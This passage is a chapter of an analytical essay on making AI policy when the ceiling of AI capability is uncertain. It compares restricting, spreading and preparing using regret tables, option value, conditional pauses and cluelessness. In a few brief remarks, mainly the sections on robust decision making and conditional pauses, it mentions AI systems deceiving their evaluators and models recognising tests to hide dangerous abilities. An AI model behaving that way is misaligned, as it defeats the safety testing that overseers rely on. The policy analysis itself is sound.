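The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, tests policies without a computer model. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, it challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether every government and company in the story is following its incentives. A treaty fails on the second question if it works only because no country looks for a way out.

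The exercise changed one of their own plans. They were writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman programmer, and realised that each country would need a way to check that the other had paused. Much of the technology for this did not exist, so they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. That programme is now one of their policy priorities.

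They use the same approach to criticise legal liability for AI developers. In their example, an American company has a powerful system that it does not fully trust, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it presses on, but it loses its lead if it stops. They cannot see how the prospect of a lawsuit would change what happens next. But they grant that liability might matter more in a scenario where criminals misuse AI, because courts would survive to make the company pay.

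That concession shows the main limit of the technique, which is that each story examines only one future, though in great detail. The AI Futures Project also dismisses retraining programmes as a response to AGI, because AGI could do the new jobs as well. If the ceiling is low, that objection mostly disappears and retraining looks sensible again. When a policy fails in one story, the writer has tested it only under that story's ceiling and needs another story to test it under the other ceiling.

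The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writers can become more confident while remaining confused about the parts their story skipped, and that people tend to overrate the likelihood of events they have imagined vividly. Its members therefore plan to write many scenarios with different starting points. They also treat a good story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder must submit to compete for a contract.

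### Putting officials through a crisis

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants make the decisions that a writer would make for the characters in a story. RAND says they play senior members of the US National Security Council, discuss a crisis involving advanced AI and recommend a response to the president. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, wants them to test assumptions and show where experts' intuitions differ.

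Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' recommendations consistently depended on whether they thought AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether it is more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. Their recommendations also depended on what they thought would deter an attacker or escalate the conflict, and on how much scientific and commercial progress they would give up for security.

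The first two judgments closely resemble the dispute over the ceiling and the choice between Restrict and Spread, so the exercises reproduced the disagreement more than they resolved it. An earlier series had a similar result. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants' advice followed their beliefs about how much the first country to reach AGI would gain.

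Participants in the virus exercises nevertheless ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. Such a system is a good candidate for a robust measure because detecting a new virus quickly is useful whether the virus came from an AI model, a conventional laboratory or a bat.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who have just spent hours responding to a simulated pandemic are likely to want pandemic surveillance, and might have put something else first after a different crisis. The exercises in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gave senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France a crisis in which criminals exploit a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Comparing priorities across different crises would be more informative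 than repeating one of them. No number of exercises can show how likely a crisis is, or whether a measure that officials liked would have worked.

### A strategy for riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose a national strategy that should hold up however AI develops. They argue that an all-out race to AGI is dangerous for the United States because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that an enemy would gain less from an attack. It would try neither to win the race nor to slow it, and would keep as many long-term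 options open as it could.

Frelinger and Mueller argue for their strategy, but nobody has yet tested it across a large set of futures. It looks strong if AI capabilities have a low ceiling, so that better defences work and the main danger is a frightened or overconfident rival. It could also work if AI is slightly too powerful for the defences that would otherwise exist, because extra investment might close the gap. It looks weakest if AI goes far beyond human ability and the threat comes from the systems themselves. Cold War deterrence worked on governments that wanted to survive, and a misaligned AI might not respond to the same threats. To cover that future, the strategy would need a trigger for restricting development, which is hard to reconcile with their refusal to slow it.

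### Robust against which futures?

An option is robust only relative to the futures it is tested against. The case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) illustrates this problem. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of life with AI, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued they must in any complex, tightly connected system. Countries that limit the damage could then overtake countries that reached advanced AI first, because a country's advantage depends on AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents. Jackson considers four futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, and resilience becomes more valuable as the accidents get worse.

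In all four futures, AI brings large benefits and only the risks vary. That is reasonable for studying competition between countries, but testing whether resilience is robust to the ceiling would also require futures in which the benefits are smaller than expected and futures in which no country recovers from the accident.

Defenders of Robust Decision Making can reply that every method needs a list of futures, and that theirs at least includes a deliberate search for the ones that make the plan fail. This is a real advantage over a two-column table. But the search covers only futures that the model can represent. If the model has no variable for AI systems that deceive their evaluators, the search will never find the futures in which that deception makes a plan fail. Outsiders who distrust the plan can suggest missing variables, though some possibilities may not have occurred to anyone.

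### Whether agreed measures are enough

A second criticism, which applies even if the list of futures is good, is that a no-regret package can be too weak in the futures where stronger action would have succeeded. Suppose the government adopts only the measures both camps accept, and that this package is worth +5 under a low ceiling and +8 under a high one (again, invented figures). It passes the no-regret test because it beats doing nothing under both. But if restrictions have an 80% chance of working, the package's regret under a high ceiling is 60 − 8 = 52, which is over the ministers' limit of 40. If that chance is 30%, its regret is 2.

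Agreement between the camps tends to leave only measures that are safe and usually modest. The measures that would help most under one ceiling are often the ones that would do most harm under the other, so one camp or the other vetoes them. The AI 2027 signatories endorsed the statement because they thought its measures were worth taking whether or not they would be sufficient against a superintelligence.

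Supporters of the package can answer that it is modest only because governments spend so little on it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics, and would welcome it if worry about AI changed that. A package ten times larger might do much more than +8, especially if AI only narrowly exceeds what existing defences can handle. Several of its measures also make Prepare work better, since a government relies on inspectors, incident reports and early warnings to restrict in time.

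This is a good reason to fund the agreed measures generously and start before the argument about the ceiling is over. It doesn't show that these measures can replace restriction if AI far outstrips the defences that money can buy. To prepare for that possibility, a government still needs a position on who may build the most capable systems, and the joint statement does not contain one.

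## Splitting effort and keeping options open

A government torn between two policies can split its effort between them, but its largest regret may then be greater than if it chose one. In the worked example, the government could put half of its effort into Restrict and half into Spread. If a policy at half scale produces half its payoff, the mixture is worth 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 30 = +5 under a low ceiling and 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−80) = −10 under a high one. Its largest regret is 70, compared with 50 for putting everything into Restrict.

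Equal shares work badly because Spread can fall 140 points short of the best option, while Restrict can fall only 50 short. If a is the share that goes to Restrict, the mixture's regret is 50a under a low ceiling and 140(1 − a) under a high one. The two regrets are equal when a is 140/190, or about 74%.

| Policy | Low ceiling | High ceiling | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% Restrict, 50% Spread | +5 | −10 | 70 |
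| 74% Restrict, 26% Spread | −7 | +24 | 37 |
| Prepare | −2 | +25 | 35 |

Even the better mixture is worse than Prepare under both ceilings. Expected value gives no reason to mix either, because a mixture's expected value is the weighted average of its parts' values and so can't exceed that of the better part. For example, at a credence of 0.3 in a high ceiling, the expected value is 4 for Restrict, −3 for Spread and 0.5 for the even split.

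### When a split beats a single bet

These calculations assume that benefits grow in proportion to effort, which is often false. Suppose a foundation can fund alignment research, which helps only if the ceiling is high, or help clinics adopt AI, which helps only if the ceiling is low. Under the ceiling that suits it, either programme would be worth 10 if it received the whole budget, but quadrupling a programme's money only doubles its benefit. At a credence of 0.3 in a high ceiling, spending everything on clinics has an expected value of 7. The best split gives about 16% of the budget to alignment research and has an expected value of 7.6.

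The gain is modest, and the less likely future gets a smaller share of the money than its probability. The gain also depends on the two programmes not interfering with each other, and Restrict and Spread do interfere. If the government pays for open releases while it licenses closed models, anyone who is refused a licence can download a substitute, so the restrictions contain nothing. At half scale they are then worth half of −20, the payoff when containment fails. The government causes both market concentration and uncontrolled release, and under a high ceiling the mixture's payoff falls to 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × (−80) = −50, with a regret of 110.

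Dividing a policy by domain usually works better than dividing it by degree, because both parts can operate at full strength. For example, a policy could restrict only models with dangerous biological skills.

### Offsetting the harm instead

A government can also choose one policy and pair it with a measure that reduces the harm that policy causes. The economist Joshua Gans treats spending of this kind as insurance. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he suggests social security for people who lose their jobs, better computer security, and a digital archive with unalterable timestamps, so that historians could expose AI-made forgeries of the past. He also wants public money for AI designs that the market neglects, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful.

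His examples offset the harms of adopting AI, but the same idea applies to restricting it. Suppose the government caps the licensed companies' prices, gives outside researchers access to their models and funds rival designs. These measures subtract 3 points but halve the 20 points of harm that Restrict does. That harm occurs under either ceiling, so both of Restrict's payoffs rise, from (−20, +60) to (−13, +67). At a credence of 0.3, Restrict is now worth 11 instead of 4. Prepare also gains, because it leads to the same restrictions later, but it rises only to about 7, so the government should restrict at once.

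Unlike a half-and-half policy, the offset improves the result under both ceilings, but it has to target the specific harm. For example, price caps do nothing about a flaw that every licensed model shares.

### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the philanthropic funder he co-founded, would divide its money between rival sets of assumptions. People disagree about questions such as how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a human's, and the answers can reverse the ranking of causes. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews that guide its staff: measurable gains in health and wellbeing, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals as well as people.

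They concede that with perfect information they might put all their resources into one worldview. They also reject plain caution as a reason to diversify, since a philanthropist who makes a bad bet doesn't go bankrupt as an investor might. Their main reason for diversifying is that the worldviews may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing them. They also cite diminishing returns, and argue that a funder with staff in several fields can expand quickly in whichever one the evidence comes to favour. They accept that a small donor, or one with stronger convictions, may sensibly pick a single cause.

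The main reason applies poorly to the ceiling, because disagreement over whether it is low or high is mostly about facts. The two practical reasons apply well to a funder but poorly to a regulator. A foundation can pay for work on both futures, but a regulator must either allow a model's release or forbid it. Even a foundation's worldviews may conflict over AI, since a grant that speeds up AI for science could undo some of the work of a grant to prevent catastrophes.

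*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) criticises giving each worldview its own budget and its own standards for spending it, because the funder then values the same goods inconsistently and misses changes that would benefit every worldview. In an invented example, a foundation gives a high-ceiling team and a low-ceiling team £5 million each per year. In the first year, £1 million buys four units of progress for the high-ceiling team and one for the low-ceiling team, and in the second year the rates are reversed. With fixed budgets, each team ends up with 25 units. If the low-ceiling team lends its first-year money to the other team and is repaid in the second year, each ends up with 40.

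The critic grants that Open Philanthropy's scheme is probably more sophisticated. The remedy is to let the teams trade between pots, which keeps the diversification and removes the waste. But each team must trust the other to repay, and an expected catastrophe gives a team a good excuse not to.

### What an open choice is worth

A government can keep a choice open until it knows more, instead of dividing its effort today. The *reversibility premium* is the extra value of an option that someone can change after learning more. Economists call the part of this premium due to learning *quasi-option value*.

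The idea comes from conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a planner could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in its natural state, but the planner will know more later. They proved that a planner who expects to learn should put a lower value on developing now than one who ignores the chance to learn. The economist Claude Henry similarly showed that year that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will take irreversible steps too readily, which he called the *irreversibility effect*. Both results hold even if the planner is not risk-averse.

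If e is the evidence that arrives before the later choice, and d stands for the actions still available then, the formula is:

quasi-option value = E[max over d of E(w(d, s) | e)] − max over d of E[w(d, s)]

E is the expected value. In the first term, the planner sees the evidence and then picks the best action. In the second, the planner picks the later action using only what is known today. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if no evidence could change the choice. The OECD notes in its text on cost-benefit analysis that the value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

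So far, we have calculated Prepare's payoff by assuming that restricting later keeps 45% of the benefit of Restrict. The 45% is the government's 60% chance of getting a timely warning if the ceiling is high, multiplied by the 75% of the benefit that restrictions keep when they start after the warning.

If the credence is 0.3 and restrictions, once passed, last for the rest of the ten years, restricting at once is worth 4. If the government waited and then restricted without new evidence, it would get three quarters of both the benefit and the harm, for an expected value of 3. If it restricts only after a warning, the expected value is 0.3 × 0.6 × 45 = 8.1. The quasi-option value is 8.1 − 3 = 5.1. Subtracting 2 for the preparations from 8.1 leaves 6.1, which is more than the 4 from restricting at once.

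Delay thus loses 1 point and preparation loses 2, while learning adds 5.1. But the chance to learn improves the government's best result by only 2.1 points, because without it the government would have restricted immediately. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) showed that quasi-option value is separate from the value of information in the whole decision, though the value of information sets a bound on quasi-option value. He added that some of these conclusions change when a planner can develop part of the land instead of all or none.

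Prepare's lead is easily lost if warnings are unreliable. If the chance of a timely warning is w, Prepare is worth −2 + 13.5w, so it falls behind Restrict when w drops below about 44%. This formula also leaves out false alarms, which are warnings that come under a low ceiling. If, under a low ceiling, there is a 20% chance that a false alarm leads the government to restrict needlessly, at a loss of 15 points, Prepare's expected value falls by 0.7 × 0.2 × 15 = 2.1, which cancels its lead. A government that plans to wait needs to know how often its warning system would miss a real danger and how often it would raise a false alarm.

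### Learning about AI by waiting or by using it

Economists have applied the same reasoning to how fast an economy should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's capability, and some sectors that switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people think one is less likely ever to come, no matter how many sectors have switched.

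In their illustration, the planner starts with a 20% credence in a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. That credence falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology when disaster strikes cannot stop using it. The best plan is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%.

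In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. When its capability grows faster, so does the potential damage from a disaster, and when future gains are very large, a slight delay matters less. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is small compared with what the technology produces. In this model, greater potential therefore justifies patience only if harm rises along with capability.

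The model also implies that companies adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax specific to each sector would correct this. If setting those taxes requires too much information, the government can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and allow it in the others.

The 40- and 60-year figures are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are, and say that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Their equations also work only if the technology's growth rate stays below the planner's discount rate, which is 4% in the illustration. Growth of 2.6% or 3.8% is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" than to an intelligence explosion.

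Gans questions the assumption that people can learn about harm without using AI. Laboratory tests may reveal that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but they are unlikely to show how a generation of pupils will study once they have chatbots. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the next period counts for 90% as much as this one (the numbers are invented). If nobody could learn anything, adoption would make sense only when the probability of harm, μ, is below 25%. But if adoption is reversible, the planner can adopt fully, see what happens and stop if AI proves harmful. That is worthwhile when:

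(1 − 4μ) + 0.9 × (1 − μ) > 0, which means μ < 39%

If adoption is irreversible, the planner should experiment on a smaller scale. With the same numbers, someone who puts the probability of harm at 20% should start with about 69% adoption instead of all of it, while someone at 26%, who would otherwise refuse, should start with about 47%. The general results show how learning changes first-period adoption. "Optimistic" describes a planner who expects the benefit to exceed the damage on average:

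| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster or unchanged if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans's argument is convincing for harms that appear on a small scale before they appear on a large one, such as fraud or lost jobs. It fails for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, because the first clear sign of the problem could be a disaster. Wide use can therefore teach us a lot about AI if the ceiling is low, but it is a poor way to find out whether the ceiling is high.

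Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. Their regulator faces a company that knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to others, or stands to gain more from success. They prove that an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows and however skewed its incentives are. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and revises it as evidence arrives. A company that goes slower than the cap does so to keep the chance to stop, and the regulator benefits from that caution too.

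They also show that this is the only such policy a regulator would still want to follow later, which partly answers the worry that a future government will move an inconvenient trigger. But the proof assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, and an election can change them. The guarantee covers ignorance about the company but not about the technology, so the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous. People who disagree about the ceiling will therefore disagree about the cap.

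### Radical optionality

The closest published match to Prepare is Winter and Bullock's *radical optionality*, a strategy in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Their argument has four premises: AI could transform society within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do or what dangers it will bring, a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and the capacity for that oversight takes years to build.

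The fourth premise is also why Prepare includes drafting the licensing law in advance. A government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late for a measured response, and may panic and regulate harshly and badly.

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology already agree on many of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend, such as reporting rules, audits and technical expertise in government. Winter and Bullock would also let employees report serious dangers even when no law has been broken. They want governments to hire more specialists than are currently needed and to help companies protect model weights from theft, since a government cannot control a system that a rival has stolen.

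Winter and Bullock also want laws that can adapt. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its best reasoning system. An agency could have updated the threshold quickly, but the legislature would have needed to pass a new bill. For similar reasons, Winter and Bullock opposed the 2025 proposal to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Congress passes so few laws that it would probably not have replaced the banned state rules with federal ones.

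"Radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit, arguing that even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition justifies the expense. The worked example suggests more restraint, because Prepare beats Restrict at a credence of 0.3 only while the preparations cost less than 4.1 points. The cost to taxpayers may never reach that level, but the burden on developers could, and the strategy depends on the claim that this burden is negligible. That claim seems fair for a short report every few months but less obvious for audits, which Winter and Bullock rate as somewhat heavier.

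Critics also fear that regulators who have the tools to intervene will use them when they don't need to. Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise otherwise. He and Winter rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators, and he adds that if the public suddenly demands action, companies may prefer a government that can act with precision. This is a sensible answer, but the supervision has to be good, because a 20% chance of needless restriction would erase Prepare's advantage in the example.

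Winter and Bullock decline to recommend broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents. This leaves another gap, since their measures would help a government notice and understand a danger but would do less to help it stop a company the following week.

### Building the brakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, wants governments and companies to develop the ability to slow AI development, which he calls "building the brakes". He argues that safety research takes time, even when AI does most of it, and that in some realistic futures humanity survives only if developers slow down to let that research catch up. In his view, anyone who accepts that such futures are realistic but opposes any means of slowing down is in effect planning to die in them.

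A company can exercise restraint without an agreement, either by using its lead for safety work or by leaving the race. Neither does much about competitors who carry on, so Carlsmith concentrates on collective restraint. He is fairly hopeful about regulation within a country, where a regulator can judge each company's safety case without building AI itself or passing secrets to competitors.

Countries find this harder, though he thinks people exaggerate how much harder. Suppose one country believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, the country is better off holding back, because racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the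 other to, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. This reasoning fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary. A rival confident of a low ceiling will race whatever the other side does.

Carlsmith expects practical problems to limit how long any international pause could last. Advanced chips come from a few companies and large data centres are hard to hide, so governments can monitor computing power. Better algorithms are much harder to detect. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if AI automated the research.

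Ending a pause safely would also be difficult. Someone would have to check that the next system is safe, and an international inspectorate that saw enough to judge an American system might pass the system's secrets to China. Governments could avoid the problem by merging their projects or letting one country enforce the rules, but both would concentrate power. Carlsmith considers this one of the most serious ways restraint could do more harm than good. He still concludes that pauses of a few years are feasible and worth serious effort alongside technical safety research.

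### Pausing on a condition

A government that can slow or stop AI development must decide when to do so. Under a *conditional pause*, developers stop building more capable systems when tests reveal a specified danger, and resume once they can show they have dealt with it. Winter and Bullock recommend the legal equivalent, "if-then" rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met.

The rule appeals to a government unsure about the ceiling because, if the ceiling is low and the tests are accurate, the pause never starts and the government gives up little. Supporters also point out that by the time a pause began, researchers would have stronger models to study and would learn more about the danger from them. Politicians can support the rule now because nobody has to stop anything they are already doing. Visible evidence of danger should also make a pause easier to sustain than a forecast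 would.

People who want an immediate pause answer that a simple ban is easier to explain and harder to game. A developer must usually train a model before testing it, and by then someone could steal it. The tests may also miss the danger, especially if the model can recognise a test. And because treaties take years to negotiate, a government that waits for the trigger before starting negotiations will not have a treaty ready to sign.

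The last point supports negotiating early, but not pausing early. Hidden abilities are a more serious problem, since they make a timely warning less likely and the whole approach depends on one. Developers could allow for this by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level, though this would cause more false alarms. Carlsmith prefers a series of checks to a single pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, and regulators could adjust the standard if, say, secret projects were catching up.

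### Waiting can be irreversible too

Arrow and Fisher's planner faced a simpler choice because only development was permanent. The OECD text points out that a policy's forgone benefits, like its costs, can be irreversible. In AI policy, "waiting" can also mean opposite things. If a government waits to restrict AI, companies can release models that nobody can recall, while if a developer waits to build it, people die of diseases that AI might have cured. Both kinds of waiting close some options, and these have to be counted before "keeping options open" can be a reason to choose either.

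The clearest loss from delay is the lives of people who die in the meantime, about 60 million each year, and Bostrom's timing model treats these deaths as the main harm. In reply, Carlsmith puts the average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%, well below Bostrom's 2.5%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. On these figures, even if a safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations receive. He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily achieve that. By the same logic, he criticises people who would keep pausing over a risk of 1% or less, or who demand something like a formal proof of safety.

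This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks the risk is substantial. It fails for someone who is sure that AI has a low ceiling, because on that view there isn't a percentage point of risk for delay to remove. They would count every year of waiting as a loss, but a smaller one than Bostrom describes, since an AI with a low ceiling would probably cure less disease.

A lost lead may be just as permanent. If democracies slow down and an authoritarian rival does not, the rival could gain a military advantage that nobody can later reverse. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this, and that it could sometimes justify going ahead despite a serious remaining risk. An agreement that binds both sides reduces the danger, but a pause also gives the trailing side time to catch up. The objection is strongest against restraint by one country and weakest against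 rules that take effect only if rivals accept them.

Some temporary measures never end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed its oldest nuclear reactors for what it called a three-month moratorium, and they never reopened. But biologists who suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed them once they had agreed on safety rules. Whether restrictions end matters a great deal in the worked example. Suppose the government restricts now. If the ceiling is low, it has a chance r of noticing and repealing the restrictions after a quarter of the ten years, which would avoid three quarters of the harm. At a credence of 0.3, Restrict is then worth 4 + 10.5r, which makes it better than Prepare when r is above 20%.

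On this result, flexibility does not always favour holding back from regulation. Still, repeal would not bring back competitors that went bankrupt under the restrictions. The case for repeal would also build slowly, because no single event can prove that the ceiling is low in the way that a dangerous system can prove it is high. A sunset clause, under which the restrictions lapse unless parliament renews them, would help by putting the burden of proof on the people who want to keep them.

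Prepare is most vulnerable to late warnings. If the chance of a timely warning is 40% instead of 60%, Prepare is worth 3.4 points, less than restricting at once. The government could act on weaker evidence, but it would face more false alarms. It could also slow development enough to give the warning time to arrive, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit would. If a cap on the growth of the largest systems raised the chance of a timely warning from 40% back to 60%, Prepare would gain 2.7 points. The cap would be worthwhile if it otherwise reduced the expected payoff by less than 2.7 points, but Prepare would stay ahead of Restrict only if that reduction were less than 2.1 points.

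## When the evidence does not settle the sign: complex cluelessness

A ministry that studies *Restrict* may find good reasons to expect the policy to prevent a catastrophe, and equally serious reasons to expect it to cause one, for example by driving research to a rival state. If nobody knows how to weigh these reasons against each other, the ministry faces *complex cluelessness*. This threatens every method described so far, because each needs a payoff table with defensible numbers.

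### Effects that cancel and effects that do not

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) starts with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when both of them reach every later point of their journeys, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. The helper has therefore changed who will exist, and what those people and their descendants will do.

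These differences persist and don't roughly cancel out. In a random walk, where each step is the same size and equally likely to go up or down, the expected distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. So whether the kindness ultimately turns out well or badly almost certainly depends on effects nobody could foresee.

Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it should not affect anyone's choice. Helping the old lady could lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so could walking past her, through a matching chain of accidents. If the two outcomes are equally likely, they cancel out in the expected-value comparison, and the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit.

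This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give possibilities equal credence when no evidence favours any of them. The principle has a bad reputation because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf. Dividing the books into "red" and "not red" gives a credence of 1/2 in red, while dividing them into ten colours gives 1/10. Greaves replies that this problem refutes only the unrestricted principle. Doctors interpreting a medical trial usually rely on some version of the principle, because the statistics start from a "flat" assumption that favours no result.

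Cluelessness is *complex* when people have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to think that they would tend to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because they may have children of their own and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be bad and that it would be good. Foreign aid might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

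The principle of indifference does not help here, because the case that the world has too many people is not symmetric with the case that it has too few. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that such effects undermine many of the rankings used by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. For example, a donation for bednets might raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and that effect could matter far more than the lives saved now.

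In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. One reason to doubt the distinction is that even helping an old lady has systematic effects, such as encouraging onlookers to be kind. The two kinds of cluelessness may therefore differ only in degree. This would matter a lot for everyday morality but little for AI policy, where the arguments about market concentration and loss of control are clearly not symmetrical.

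### A range of credences

Greaves explores complex cluelessness with *imprecise credences*, which are ranges of probabilities for cases where the evidence does not single out one number. Suppose the government thinks its credence in a high ceiling, p, could reasonably be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, and that choosing a number within that range would be arbitrary. The options then have these expected values:

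| Option | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restrict | −16 | −12 | +28 |
| Spread | +24.5 | +19 | −36 |
| Prepare | −0.65 | +0.7 | +14.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a rule called *maximality*, the government rejects an option only if a single other option has a higher expected value at every credence in the range. Prepare beats Do nothing at every credence from 0.1 to 0.6, so the government can reject Do nothing. The other three options remain because each is best somewhere in the range: Spread at the bottom, Prepare between 0.23 and 0.34, and Restrict at the top.

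If the range starts at 0.05 instead, the government can't reject any option. Prepare is slightly worse than Do nothing at 0.05, and Spread is much worse than Do nothing at 0.6, so no single option beats Do nothing across the whole range. The result changes when the lower limit crosses about 0.07, the credence at which Prepare and Do nothing break even. Few ministries could defend the claim that the evidence supports a lower limit of 0.08 but not 0.07.

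Greaves considers two other rules. The stricter one permits an option only if no other option beats it on any credence in the range, and in this example it permits nothing. Under the other rule, it is indeterminate whether an option is permissible if it is best on some credences but not on others, as Restrict, Spread and Prepare are. Do nothing would be impermissible even with the wider range, because some other option beats it at every credence, though not always the same one.

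Greaves tentatively finds the rule with indeterminacy the most promising, because it best explains why these choices feel so uncomfortable. Under maximality, a clueless person can pick either option without worrying, as they could between two equally good ones. Greaves also allows that a rational person might settle on a single credence, in which case the problem disappears.

Being unable to rank two options is different from judging them equally good. If Restrict and Prepare were equally good, making Restrict 1 point better would make it the better choice. With a range from 0.1 to 0.6, the same improvement would still leave Restrict worse than Prepare at one end and better at the other. Small pieces of new evidence therefore often don't settle the choice.

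The government could still choose by applying minimax regret to these expected values. The largest regret is 18.3 for Prepare, 31 for Restrict and 64 for Spread, so the rule favours Prepare. This is a sensible way to limit mistakes, but it does not show that Prepare is likely to have the best consequences.

### The argument from unawareness

A range for p still assumes that the government knows what each outcome is worth. *Unawareness* means not having conceived of some possible outcomes, or conceiving of them too coarsely to value them. "Humans stay in control of AI", for example, covers both a flourishing democracy and a permanent tyranny. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its title with Greaves's paper, argues that unawareness leaves *impartial altruists* unable to justify preferring any action to any other. An impartial altruist cares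 about everyone an action affects, however far away in space or time. The argument has three premises:

1. **Normative premise.** To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, people must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A follows a good rule of thumb.
2. **Conceptual premise.** If people understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no basis for expecting this idealised self to rate A higher than B, lower or the same. They should not assign precise expected values to the actions, and they should not force themselves to make a best guess either.
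3. **Empirical premise.** People's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

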